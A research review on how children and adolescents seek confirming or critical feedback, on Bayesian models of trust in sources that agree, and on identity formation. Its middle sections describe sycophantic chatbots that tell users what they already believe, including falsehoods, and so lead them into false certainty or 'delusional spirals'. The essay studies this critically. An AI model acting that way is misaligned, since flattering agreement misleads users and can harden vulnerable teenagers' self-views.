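Researchers in the Netherlands tested what children look for just after being judged. They gave pupils aged 10 to 12 a self-esteem questionnaire and selected 75 whose scores fell in the top or bottom fifth. About two weeks later, each child took part in "Survivor", supposedly an online contest against four other children. A webcam took the child's picture, the child answered some personal questions, and 16 judges of about the same age supposedly rated how likeable the child was. The computer then announced that the child had come first or last, a result the researchers had assigned at random.

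Each child had five minutes to read the judges' comments. Whatever the verdict, eight judges had written favourable comments and eight had written unfavourable ones, and the computer recorded how long the child spent on each. Children with high self-esteem spent an average of 173 of the 300 seconds on favourable comments, and the verdict made no clear difference. Children with low self-esteem divided their time about evenly after coming last, but after coming first they preferred the favourable comments, as the children with high self-esteem did.

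The researchers argue that this contradicts self-verification theory, under which praise that clashes with a self-view should lead people to seek criticism. Mildly depressed adults did so, but the children did the opposite. The researchers suggest that a child's low opinion of themselves isn't yet ingrained, so one success can suspend it for a while.

A defender of the theory could reply that it never applied to self-views like these. The low group's average score was 13.5 on a scale from 6 to 24, just below the midpoint of 15, so many of these children probably had mixed feelings about themselves rather than a settled belief that they were worthless. The reply is fair, but if defenders can call a self-view too weak whenever children choose praise, no experiment with children could count against the theory. Defenders would need to measure how certain children are of their self-views before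 the children choose, and say how much certainty is enough for the theory to apply.

A more interesting explanation is that winning changed how the children saw themselves. A child who has just won a likeability contest may believe, at least briefly, that they are likeable, and favourable comments would confirm that belief. The researchers didn't measure self-esteem again after the verdict, so the experiment can't rule this out. This matters for affirming chatbots because a child in this position would be seeking confirmation of a self-view that someone else had just given them.

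Timing is less likely to explain the result, because five minutes should have been long enough for participants to have second thoughts about the praise. However, a total for the whole five minutes could hide a shift towards criticism near the end.

The experiment also has weaknesses unrelated to the theory. Only 35 children had low self-esteem, and the key result is almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because an earlier experiment found a similar pattern in children with symptoms of depression, using a direct question about which feedback they wanted. The later experiment also had no neutral verdict, so it can't show whether winning made the children with low self-esteem want praise more or losing made them want it less.

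### Certainty, and changes over a school year

In *Feedback Seeking in Early Adolescence*, Rosen, Principe and Langlois (2013) had 90 pupils in sixth to eighth grade rate their ability in different areas, how certain they were of each rating and how important each area was to them. The pupils then chose between positive and negative feedback from a peer they didn't know. Those with both strengths and weaknesses were more likely to ask for negative feedback about a weakness than about a strength. An analysis of the whole sample using all three ratings also supported self-verification.

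This supports the finding that children's requests vary with their self-view in each area, but it doesn't show that the children preferred criticism. A pupil who asked for criticism of weaknesses 40% of the time and of strengths 10% of the time would fit the result but still mostly want praise. Support from the three ratings together also doesn't establish that the pupils who were surest of themselves wanted confirmation most.

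Asking for criticism seems to be partly a lasting tendency, not just a passing reaction to circumstances. Another team followed 478 American pupils aged 11 to 14 for 11 months. On a questionnaire, pupils picked questions they might ask someone, from "Am I fun to hang around with?" to one suggesting that their own face was ugly. The number of self-critical questions they picked at the start correlated at .40 with the number they picked at the end. The underlying tendency was probably steadier than that, because the questionnaire was a noisy measure.

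Girls who sought more criticism had more symptoms of depression 11 months later and saw their best friend as more critical of them. Boys who sought more criticism were less popular with classmates. The link with depression was weak, accounting for about 1% of the differences in pupils' symptoms in a preliminary analysis that allowed for earlier symptoms. It may also have causes that the researchers didn't measure.

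The evidence is less clear for the reverse link, in which depression leads to later requests for criticism, as self-verification theory predicts. Depression predicted these requests in a simple analysis but not in the full model. The second result is only weak evidence against the theory, because the full model controlled for self-worth, which is part of what is supposed to drive the requests.

### How feedback changes young people's view of themselves

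A child can also be affected by feedback they didn't seek. Rodman, Powers and Somerville reported in 2017 that early adolescents tended to think less of themselves when peers rejected them, while adults tended to think less of the people who had rejected them. This would make young people's self-views easier to change, whatever kind of feedback they prefer. But the finding concerns rejection, and approval may not change self-views as much.

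Adolescents can have self-views definite enough to affect how they respond to feedback. In *Adolescents’ affective and neural responses to parental praise and criticism*, comments from parents lowered adolescents' mood when the comments didn't fit the adolescents' beliefs about themselves. Criticism that seemed not to apply lowered it more than praise that seemed not to apply. Adults responded in much the same way to comments from strangers, which suggests that people can notice when a comment doesn't fit them before their self-concept has settled.

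The most recent direct comparison of age groups isn't reliable. Chen (2025), in *A comparative study of state self-esteem responses to social media feedback loops*, showed 120 Chinese adolescents and 120 adults a mock social media profile with positive, neutral or negative comments. Chen reports that the comments affected adolescents' self-esteem more. However, participants only imagined that the profile was theirs, and Chen didn't measure their self-esteem beforehand. Chen also reports a large overall difference in self-esteem between the age groups, but the published averages imply a gap of about 0.06 points on a five-point scale, far too small to produce that result.

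### Weaker, or more dependent on context?

In the closest match between ages, children's wish for verification was about as strong as adults'. When 12-year-olds chose questions about their best and worst topics, 67% of their choices invited praise on the best topics and 39% on the worst. For the women students in Swann's computer experiment, the figures were 65% and 38%. If the wish were simply weaker in young people, it should have been weaker here too. The samples were small and the tasks weren't identical, but the results don't suggest that children with a clear view of their weaknesses care less than adults about having it confirmed.

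Children did not seek verification when choosing a companion, when the feedback concerned their worth as a whole person, or when they had just won a contest. Adults also prefer admirers when they risk rejection, so the companion result isn't specific to people whose self-concept is still forming. The contest result might be, because children and mildly depressed adults reacted to unexpected praise in opposite ways. This evidence suggests that young people's wish for verification is more context-dependent than generally weak, and that recent praise may affect it more than it does in adults.

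That conclusion applies mainly to young people with definite self-views. Most of these experiments compared children who rated themselves very high with children who rated themselves very low, which left out many who were in between or undecided. A teenager who can't say whether they are shy, for example, might want verification much less, and most of these studies would not have detected that.

The feedback also came from peers, puppets or parents, not machines. If the results carry over to chatbots, one that starts by praising children puts them in much the same position as the contest winners, who went on to read more praise even if they had thought poorly of themselves two weeks earlier.

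## Formal models of trust in a source that agrees

Most self-verification experiments left out undecided people. Formal models can suggest how feedback affects this group, because they treat certainty as a number that can take any value. The models relevant to affirmation are Bayesian, which means they describe someone who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability when evidence arrives.

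### Learning about oneself and the source together

A remark about someone's character is evidence about both that person and how well the speaker judges people. In *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, Markant (2025) modeled someone who learns about both at once. A is whether the person has a trait, such as being friendly, and R is whether the source is reliable. D is the feedback, either "You are friendly" (D = 1) or "You are NOT friendly" (D = 0). A reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one answers at random.

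| Person has the trait (A) | Source is reliable (R) | Chance of hearing "You are friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0.5 |

The person begins with a probability of having the trait, p(A), and a probability that the source is reliable, p(R). After the feedback, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for each combination of the two:

p(A, R | D) = p(D | A, R) × p(A) × p(R) / p(D)

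Suppose a teenager is 90% sure of being a friendly person and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable or to answer at random, so p(R) is 0.5. The chatbot then says the teenager is friendly. This could happen because the chatbot is reliable and the teenager is friendly (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), or because the chatbot answered at random and happened to say so (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The teenager's trust in the chatbot therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. If the teenager had been only 60% sure, trust would have risen to about 0.55.

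Markant reports how trust changes but not how far the self-view moves. The self-view figures in this table were derived separately from the same equation.

| After one statement, starting from p(R) = 0.5 | Firm self-view (0.90) | Weak self-view (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after agreement | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Trust after disagreement | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Self-view after agreement | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Self-view after disagreement | 0.75 | 0.33 |

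Agreement moves the weak self-view by 22 percentage points and the firm one by 6. Agreement therefore earns less trust from people who are unsure of themselves, but it changes their self-views more. The larger change depends on measuring in percentage points, because agreement triples the odds for both self-views, from 1.5 to 4.5 and from 9 to 27. Percentage points seem the better measure here, because someone who is 60% sure may still try the alternative, while someone who is 82% sure may not.

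A completely undecided person, at 0.50, has no opinion to check the chatbot against, so their trust doesn't change whatever it says. Their self-view still moves to 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the chatbot's statement. This fits the 1984 experiment in which people who were uncertain of a self-view tended to give way to a confident partner.

Someone who follows the model prefers a source that agrees with them only because that source seems more accurate, since the model doesn't include a wish for confirmation. Gregg gave the same explanation for why people with low self-esteem choose critics.

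Trust also carries over from one trait to the next. Four agreements about firm self-views raise trust from 0.50 to 0.91, while four about weak self-views raise it only to 0.67. With trust at 0.91, a single statement about a new trait would move an undecided person's self-view from 0.50 to 0.96. In the model, a source therefore gains most influence over unsettled self-views by first agreeing about settled ones. A chatbot that had rightly agreed that a teenager was loyal and good at maths would be more convincing when it added that they were not cut out for university. The same process could also be helpful. Markant suggests a therapist might confirm some of a patient's negative self-views to earn the trust needed to challenge others.

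### An "AI" that judged people's traits

Markant tested the predictions about trust on 156 adults recruited online. The participants rated themselves on 16 traits and answered three questions like those in a job interview. Markant told them that an AI model would use their answers to predict their personality, then showed them four predictions, such as "Yes, you are respectful." The predictions all matched the self-ratings for half the participants and all contradicted them for the other half. They concerned either traits central to most people's self-concept that the participant had rated most decisively, or peripheral traits that the participant had rated closest to the middle of the scale.

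Participants rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100 before and after the predictions. Agreement raised their ratings and disagreement lowered them, and both effects were larger for central traits (for the interaction, F(1,152) = 28.22, p < .001). The extra loss of trust when the AI contradicted a central trait was clear (t = 5.40, p < .001), but the extra gain when it confirmed one was only just significant (t = 2.06, p = .04). The model predicts the same imbalance, because a source gains 0.14 of extra trust for agreeing with a firm self-view and loses 0.33 for disagreeing.

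Participants also wanted more predictions after agreement than after disagreement (p = .03), and wanted predictions about positive traits more than about negative ones. The model doesn't explain the second preference, which looks like self-enhancement.

Most participants thought well of themselves, so predictions that confirmed their self-views were usually flattering, and some of the increase in trust may have been a response to the flattery. The central traits also mattered more to participants than the peripheral ones, so it is hard to attribute the difference to certainty alone. Participants were 38 years old on average, and Markant didn't ask them to rate themselves again after the experiment. The results therefore support the claim that agreement increases trust less when people are uncertain about themselves, but the experiment didn't test whether agreement changes those people's self-views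 more.

People might keep trusting a source that disagrees with them if they consider it an expert. Markant cites work by Szumowska and colleagues (2022) in which people preferred confirming feedback from a peer but were more willing to read contradictory feedback from an expert. In the model, trust that starts at 0.95 falls only to 0.79 after the source contradicts a firm self-view. Users who already regard a chatbot as an expert may tolerate more disagreement from it than developers fear.

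### A source that might agree with everyone

Markant's unreliable source answers at random, whereas a sycophantic chatbot repeats what the user already thinks. If the teenager believes that the chatbot is equally likely to be a perfect judge or to agree with everyone, its agreement now lowers their trust, because a perfect judge would agree only if the teenager were right. Trust falls from 0.50 to 0.47 if the self-view is firm and to 0.38 if it is weak.

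The self-view rises anyway, from 0.90 to 0.95 or from 0.60 to 0.75, because the chatbot might still be a good judge. This variation on the model is untested, but it suggests that a user can become more suspicious of a chatbot and more convinced by it at the same time. Only someone who was sure that the chatbot agreed with everyone would be unaffected by its agreement.

### Chatbots that share the user's traits

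A chatbot might also gain trust by resembling the user, without describing the user. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 100 adults recruited for each. Each person chatted with two versions of a GPT-4 model and then rated statements such as "I felt that they understood me."

In the first experiment, one chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. On average, people felt closer to the calm chatbot. The more anxious participants were, the closer they tended to feel to the anxious chatbot (ρ = .30), but their anxiety had no clear link with how they felt about the calm one. These correlations don't show whether the most anxious participants actually preferred the anxious chatbot.

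The next experiment compared extroverted and introverted chatbots. Extroverts felt closer to the extroverted chatbot than introverts did (ρ = .28), but introverts showed no special liking for the introverted one (ρ = .02). In the last experiment, the researchers gave one chatbot the participant's own scores on five broad personality traits and the other the reverse. Of the 100 participants, 64 felt closer to the chatbot that matched them.

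A simpler possible explanation for that result is that participants liked the friendlier chatbot. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so reversing their scores produces a disagreeable chatbot. The matching chatbots sent more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and the preference for them was strongest among agreeable and extroverted people.

A larger experiment, reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), found little benefit from matching a chatbot's personality to the user's. The 1,000 participants, all UK adults, spent a few minutes talking with a chatbot about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. Extroverts and introverts trusted the extroverted chatbot equally, and introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did. People trusted a chatbot more if it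 shared their opinion, and this effect was about three times as large as the effect of personality.

In an experiment on opinions about space exploration, people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them, even though they rated it as less persuasive. Markant's model is consistent with both results, because in the model disagreement lowers trust in a source but changes beliefs more than agreement does. The experiment didn't test self-views, but it suggests that trust in a source may be a poor measure of its influence.

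### How a chatbot can mislead an ideal reasoner

One agreeable reply has a limited effect in these models. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a long conversation. It was written to explain cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after talking to a chatbot at length. A support group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

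In this model, developed largely at MIT, the user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50:50. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
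3. On a sycophantic turn, the chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the claim is false. On any other turn, it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5, so a user becomes 99% sure of a falsehood once the replies supporting it outnumber the others by 12. The loop comes from the opening step, where a user who happens to voice the false view gets support for it and becomes more likely to voice it again, so someone thinking aloud can end up convinced of whatever they said first.

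The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Half the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood when every turn was sycophantic, compared with almost none when the chatbot was impartial. Sycophancy on only 10% of turns raised the rate measurably. A chatbot that made claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer people than a sycophantic one.

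Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped more. Informed users were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of turns were sycophantic, but above 50% the flattery became easier to detect. When the chatbot was also limited to true facts, its bias was harder for informed users to notice.

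The users who were misled half the time fit the word "ideal" in the paper's title only in that they calculated probabilities correctly. They wrongly assumed that the chatbot was impartial, and the large effect depends on this misplaced trust. Probability theory implies that a user with accurate expectations who starts at 50:50 will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 100, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible.

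The model's realism also depends on how often chatbots are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rate of 50% to 70%, citing tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025). *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that in those tests, which used medical and mathematical questions, chatbots gave way to users in 58.2% of cases but abandoned a correct answer in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often newer chatbots agree with people's descriptions of themselves.

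Batista and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion through a different analysis. In it, the chatbot produces examples that would be likely if the user's current guess were right, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence. Each user becomes surer of their own guess, but across many users the share who favour each guess stays the same on average, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

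In an experiment testing this, 557 adults tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot supplied further sequences. When these were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, only 5.9% found it, yet average confidence rose by 5.4 points.

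The experiment provides stronger evidence about participants' confidence than about their ability to discover the rule. Of those whose chatbot was instructed to fit their guesses, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those whose chatbot was instructed to contradict them, a difference that could be chance. But confidence rose by 9.5 points with the chatbot that fit their guesses and fell by 20.6 points with the one that contradicted them. False confidence is the more relevant danger for someone exploring an identity, because a person who feels sure has less reason to look at alternatives.

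Some evidence suggests that users and chatbots influence each other in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. The logs came from people who had reported psychological harm, so they can't show how common delusional spirals are. With so many messages, even a weak influence of chatbots on users could also improve the fit.

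### When the belief is about oneself

A chatbot user who believes "I'm not a people person" supplies most of the evidence for that belief and can act in ways that make it true, whereas the user's beliefs about vaccines don't affect how safe vaccines are.

A chatbot usually knows only what the user has told it. Even if it never invents anything, it could reinforce a teenager's belief that they dislike company by reminding them of the party they left early and leaving out the friend they talked to until midnight. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user hears only from the chatbot, whereas a teenager goes to school the next day and may find that they enjoy company after all. That should slow the spiral, unless the teenager has started avoiding social occasions.

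If they do avoid company, the belief may come true. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this process in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) quotes his definition, in which a false idea of the situation leads to new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". A classroom experiment suggests that descriptions of character can work this way. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), researchers repeatedly told some fifth graders that they were neat and tidy, and told others that they should be. The children told they were already tidy improved considerably more. A less useful description could also change behaviour to match it.

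Evidence that AI predictions are self-fulfilling is weaker. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a box containing $1 and a second box that contained $3 only if an AI had predicted they would take the second box alone. Taking both always paid $1 more, because the contents were already fixed. In one of their studies, 41% took only the second box, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents. Many people apparently reasoned as if the AI had correctly predicted their choice.

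When participants repeated the task five times with an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, more of them did so over time. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but participants may simply have learned from losing money, since anyone who took only the second box in that condition found it empty. The choice also had nothing to do with their character.

If believing something about oneself can make it true, accuracy is not enough to judge a chatbot's agreement. A teenager might become either solitary or sociable by deciding that they already are, and either belief would end up correct. They can't tell from present evidence which belief to adopt, because the outcome depends partly on their choice. In Chandra and colleagues' model, harm means becoming sure of something false. But this teenager may end up with an accurate self-view and a life that suits them less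 well than the other would have.

The timing of agreement also matters. The Pólya urn, a standard model from probability theory, illustrates why. In this example, a teenager starts out remembering one sociable week and one solitary week. The chance that the next week is solitary equals the share of remembered weeks that were solitary, and each new week is added to memory. That share eventually settles, and its expected final value always equals its current value, which is 50% at the start.

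Suppose a chatbot's endorsement of the solitary identity counts as two extra solitary weeks. An endorsement at the start raises the expected final share of solitary weeks to 75%. If it comes when the teenager already remembers ten weeks of each kind, the share rises only to 55%. Even though nobody has said anything false, the same endorsement has a larger lasting effect on someone with less experience.

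Other people can add to the effect. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extended Chandra and colleagues' model to include someone the user talks to afterwards. In this model, users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic almost never became convinced of the falsehood, but they still passed on 85% to 95% as much bias as users who didn't know. The model covers beliefs about the world, but something similar might happen with beliefs about oneself. If a teenager came to see themselves as a loner and told a friend, the friend might start treating them as one and stop inviting them out. The teenager could then take the friend's behaviour as independent confirmation.

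The urn calculation leaves out temperament, which may return people to their usual behavior. A naturally sociable teenager who withdraws for a month may feel lonely and start seeing friends again, whatever the chatbot said. The stronger this tendency, the less an early endorsement matters in the long run.

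## Long-term studies of how identities form

In the urn example, an endorsement had the largest lasting effect on a teenager with little experience to weigh against it. Psychologists have followed real teenagers for years, recording who was exploring, who had committed and who later changed course. Their results show how often people commit without exploring, how long they stay that way and how they fare. The psychologists didn't record what chatbots told participants, and most collected their data before chatbots were in common use.

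### Interviews and questionnaires

Marcia measured identity status with an interview that researchers still use. For *Change Within Stability* (2026), Larsson, Carlsson and colleagues interviewed 105 Swedes at ages 25, 29, 33 and 39 about work, romantic relationships, parenthood and how they balanced work with family. The interviewer gave each person a status for each topic and one overall, based on how firmly they had committed and whether they had considered alternatives. A second researcher re-coded 20 interviews from each round and agreed on the overall status in 85% to 95% of them.

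Larger studies mostly use questionnaires. The Utrecht-Management of Identity Commitments Scale has 26 statements about a person's education and best friend. Some measure commitment ("My education gives me certainty in life") and others measure in-depth exploration, such as thinking a lot about the friend. The rest measure reconsideration, which means comparing a present commitment with alternatives. Someone who often thinks they should find a different best friend would score high on reconsideration.

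*Identity Formation in Early and Middle Adolescents From Various Ethnic Groups* (Crocetti, Rubini and colleagues, 2008) grouped 1,952 adolescents by their scores for these three processes and found five statuses. Four were Marcia's, and the fifth was searching moratorium, in which people have strong commitments and examine them closely but still look for alternatives. An example would be a contented medical student who keeps reading about architecture courses.

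The questionnaire that Verschueren and colleagues used measures exploration in more detail. One item for exploration in breadth is "I regularly think over a number of different plans for the future". An item for exploration in depth covers how regularly respondents discuss their plans with other people. A teenager who now discusses plans with a chatbot instead could explore as much as before and still get a lower score.

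Questionnaires record what people are doing now, while interviewers also ask how they came to their current choices. Suppose a 19-year-old spent two years comparing careers, chose nursing and stopped looking. An interviewer would probably classify them as achieved, but a questionnaire might classify them as foreclosed because they are no longer exploring. Questionnaire figures for foreclosure may therefore include people who explored earlier.

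Interviews have a different weakness, because people's accounts of their past change. Between the ages of 33 and 39, eight people in the Swedish study left achievement. Nobody entered diffusion and only two entered moratorium, so at least six of the eight moved to foreclosure. Some may have taken on new commitments without exploring, and others may have described the same past differently. One participant, Louise, recalled at 33 that she had once wanted to be single to know she could manage alone. At 39 she left this out and said of wanting a relationship, "I think I've always known". Her overall status stayed the same, but a similar omission could make someone else look foreclosed.

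### How often people change status

*Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood* (Kroger, Martinussen and Marcia, 2010) combined 124 studies from 1966 to 2005. In the longitudinal studies, an average of 36% of participants moved to a more advanced identity status, 15% moved to a less advanced one and 49% kept the same status. In comparisons between age groups, the share in moratorium rose until age 19 and then fell. Large proportions of people had still not reached achievement by young adulthood, so not having reached it isn't a sign that something unusual has happened to a person.

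Researchers disagree about which changes count as an advance. Larsson and colleagues treat a move from moratorium to foreclosure as a step backwards, because the person has stopped exploring without reaching achievement. *On the progression and stability of adolescent identity formation* (Meeus, van de Schoot and colleagues, 2010) counts a very similar move as progress. The study followed 923 younger and 390 older Dutch adolescents through five rounds of questionnaires, covering ages 12 to 20. Of these participants, 63% kept the same status throughout, and seven kinds of move accounted for the general progress among the rest.

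| Starting status | Moves that counted as progress |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | To moratorium or early closure |
| Moratorium | To closure or achievement |
| Searching moratorium | To closure or achievement |
| Early closure | To achievement |

Early closure and closure are two forms of foreclosure. People moved into early closure from diffusion, where they aren't searching, and into closure after a period of searching, called moratorium. A teenager who stopped exploring because a chatbot had endorsed an early option would probably appear in these data as moving from moratorium to closure, and the researchers would record healthy development.

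The disagreement is partly about what matters in an identity. Larsson and colleagues cite Meeus's argument that having commitments matters more than how a person arrived at them. The move from early closure to achievement gives his view some support, because it shows that people can make a commitment first and examine it later. On this view, an early endorsement does little harm as long as the person remains able to question it.

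*Identity Formation in Adolescence* (Klimstra, Hale and colleagues, 2010) also followed 923 younger and 390 older adolescents through five rounds, but looked at the separate processes instead of the statuses. Average commitment hardly changed. In-depth exploration rose in the older group, and reconsideration fell among boys, apart from a temporary rise at around 16 to 18, when many were changing schools. Girls reconsidered their commitments less than boys throughout. A study that found boys reconsidering less after a year with a chatbot would therefore need a comparison group to show that age alone didn't explain the change.

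The usual trend also depends on which process researchers measure. *Adolescents' Identity Formation* reports that exploration in breadth, exploration in depth and ruminative exploration all rose on average in middle adolescence, while commitment stayed level. A chatbot that reduces exploration at that age might therefore only slow its rise, and researchers would see no decline.

Klimstra and colleagues acknowledge that yearly questionnaires can miss short crises. A teenager might consider leaving a religion, discuss it with a chatbot for a month and drop the idea between two questionnaires. The records would show only a stable commitment.

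### Daily doubts and later uncertainty

In *Daily Identity Dynamics in Adolescence Shaping Identity in Emerging Adulthood* (2021), Becht, Nelemans and colleagues measured these shorter changes. They followed 494 Dutch people from age 13 to 24. For the first five years, participants answered questions online every weekday for three separate weeks a year, 75 days in total. Each day they rated how much their best friend and their school had made them feel confident about themselves, how often they had thought about that friend and school, and whether they should look for a different friend or school. From age 18, they filled in a longer questionnaire every year or two, and the researchers grouped them by how their answers changed over time.

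| Status between 18 and 24 | Friendship | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 16% | 15% |
| Achievement | 11% | 39% |
| Closure | 73% | 46% |

A person can be searching for an identity in one part of life and settled in another. Almost half of the participants in moratorium about friendship were in closure about education. An overall identity status could therefore hide the effect of conversations with AI about, say, religion or sexuality.

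Adolescents who had more daily doubts were more likely to be uncertain later. For each additional unit of daily reconsideration, the odds of later being in moratorium rather than achievement were 2.2 times as high for friendship and 2.6 times as high for education. Adolescents with stronger daily commitment had lower odds of moratorium. For education, doubts that persisted from one day to the next also predicted moratorium.

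Participants who reconsidered more as teenagers were not reliably more likely to end up in achievement than in closure, and the estimates leaned slightly the other way. These results don't support the idea that searching in adolescence leads people to achievement. Participants who ended up in achievement about friendship had spent more time as teenagers thinking about the best friend they already had. The same tendency appeared for education but was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

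The daily question about reconsideration is a poor measure of exploration, so these results are only weak evidence against the view that more exploration is always better. A 14-year-old who is being bullied might agree that they should look for a different school without having considered what kind of person they want to be. Choosing between best friends is also quite different from choosing a career or a faith.

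The daily answers are also relevant to whether certainty reduces interest in alternatives. When participants felt more committed than usual to their best friend, they reported less reconsideration than usual the next day. The average effect was tiny (−0.06 in standardised units), and reconsideration reduced next-day commitment more strongly than commitment reduced next-day reconsideration. A small daily effect could build up over time, but these figures don't suggest that one reassuring conversation would normally end a person's search for alternatives.

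Teenagers whose doubts about their friend dropped more sharply when their commitment rose were more likely to be in moratorium as young adults than in achievement or closure. If sudden certainty led people to settle early, these teenagers should have been in closure more often. Perhaps their doubts returned. The researchers didn't find this pattern for education, and they don't know what made participants feel more committed on a given day.

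Yearly studies that compare people with their own usual levels suggest that doubt can be useful. *Dynamics of Identity Development in Adolescence*, a review by Branje, de Moor and colleagues (2021), describes Dutch research in which adolescents who reconsidered their friendships more than usual in one year had stronger commitments the next. The review also cites a study in which people with a more coherent sense of identity than usual explored more a year later. This second finding supports the idea that affirmation could encourage exploration by making people feel secure, though feeling coherent isn't the same as being told one is right.

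### Whether foreclosure is harmful

The strongest recent evidence that foreclosure can be healthy comes from *Identity Statuses and Psychosocial Adjustment in Chinese Adolescents* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,666 pupils in their last year of school in Zhejiang province, China. The table gives average scores for the five groups the researchers found. "Undifferentiated" pupils scored near the middle on every identity process, and "avoidant" pupils had fairly weak commitments that they didn't examine closely.

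| Status | Pupils | Anxiety (20 to 80) | Well-being (1 to 7) | Resilience (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure | 174 | 31.1 | 6.17 | 4.07 |
| Searching moratorium | 977 | 31.2 | 6.05 | 3.86 |
| Undifferentiated | 2,161 | 34.2 | 5.36 | 3.59 |
| Avoidant | 1,252 | 35.9 | 4.40 | 3.19 |
| Diffusion | 102 | 34.6 | 4.45 | 3.12 |

Foreclosed pupils were the most resilient, but they had similar levels of anxiety and well-being to pupils in searching moratorium, who had strong commitments but were still considering alternatives. Continued searching was therefore not associated with greater distress among pupils who already had strong commitments. No achievement group emerged, so the results can't show whether the foreclosed pupils would have been better off if they had explored before committing.

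The foreclosed group was also small, and whether it appeared depended on how many groups the researchers sorted pupils into. Judging by the percentages, foreclosed pupils seem to have been grouped with avoidant pupils, whose well-being was much lower, when the researchers used four groups instead of five. A group of the same size reappeared with seven groups but not with six.

Gao and colleagues suggest that praise from parents and teachers might explain why foreclosed pupils felt so well, though they didn't measure praise. If so, the benefit came from approval rather than from foreclosure itself, and the pupils might feel worse once the approval stopped. The researchers also couldn't distinguish pupils who believed in their commitments from those who were doing what adults expected.

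Foreclosure may suit people whose surroundings reward the path they are already on. Chinese pupils preparing for the national university entrance exam have a clear goal and little time for other interests. *Identity processes and distress*, a study of university students in Ecuador, found that foreclosed students had the fewest academic difficulties, which the researchers linked partly to the support that collectivist cultures offer. Students who are sure of their course may get better marks in many countries. Where families expect a say in the decision, following the family's wishes may also bring help and approval.

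Within a single country, foreclosure seems to vary with employment. In the Flemish data, 26% of employed people were foreclosed, compared with 13% of college students. A job may leave less room to explore, or people who see no need to explore may start work sooner. Gender patterns vary too. Girls made up 68% of the foreclosed pupils in the Chinese study, whereas foreclosure was relatively more common among men in the Flemish data and in the Swedish data at age 39. These differences make it unlikely that foreclosure has one cause or the same consequences everywhere.

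There is also evidence that foreclosure has drawbacks, some of which a well-being questionnaire would not measure. *Dimensions of Identity and Subjective Quality of Life in Adolescents* summarises research in which foreclosed people were conscientious and content, but also more authoritarian, more conventional in their moral thinking and less tolerant of information that threatened their beliefs. People with little tolerance for such information might particularly like a chatbot that agrees with them. But these are correlations, and people who dislike having their beliefs challenged may be less likely to explore.

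*Personal identity in college and the work context* (Luyckx, Klimstra and colleagues, 2013) followed students and employed people over time. Those on an achieved path did best on measures including self-esteem, depressive symptoms and community involvement, and those in troubled diffusion did worst. This suggests that foreclosure is less favourable than achievement but much better than constant worry about who to be.

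A survey that questions people only once can't establish what causes these differences, however large it is. In *Examining the Light and Dark Sides of Emerging Adults' Identity*, Schwartz and colleagues (2011) surveyed an ethnically diverse sample of 9,034 students at 30 US universities. They found all four of Marcia's statuses, including foreclosure, and also measured psychological functioning and risky behaviour. To find out whether foreclosure harms people, researchers would have to know how they were doing before they foreclosed.

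### Firm and temporary foreclosure

The harm may also depend on how long foreclosure lasts. In 1995, Jane Kroger distinguished firm foreclosure, in which people hold on to commitments they have never questioned, from a temporary kind that ends when they begin to explore. Two 15-year-olds who share their parents' religion without having considered another would look the same on a questionnaire, but one might start asking questions at university while the other never does.

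The Swedish interviews give some idea of how common firm foreclosure is in adults. Of the 34 people who were foreclosed at 25, 15 (44%) were also foreclosed at 29, 33 and 39. Achievement was about as stable, with 22 of 45 people (49%) keeping that status throughout. This suggests that commitments made without exploration are not much more fragile than those made after it.

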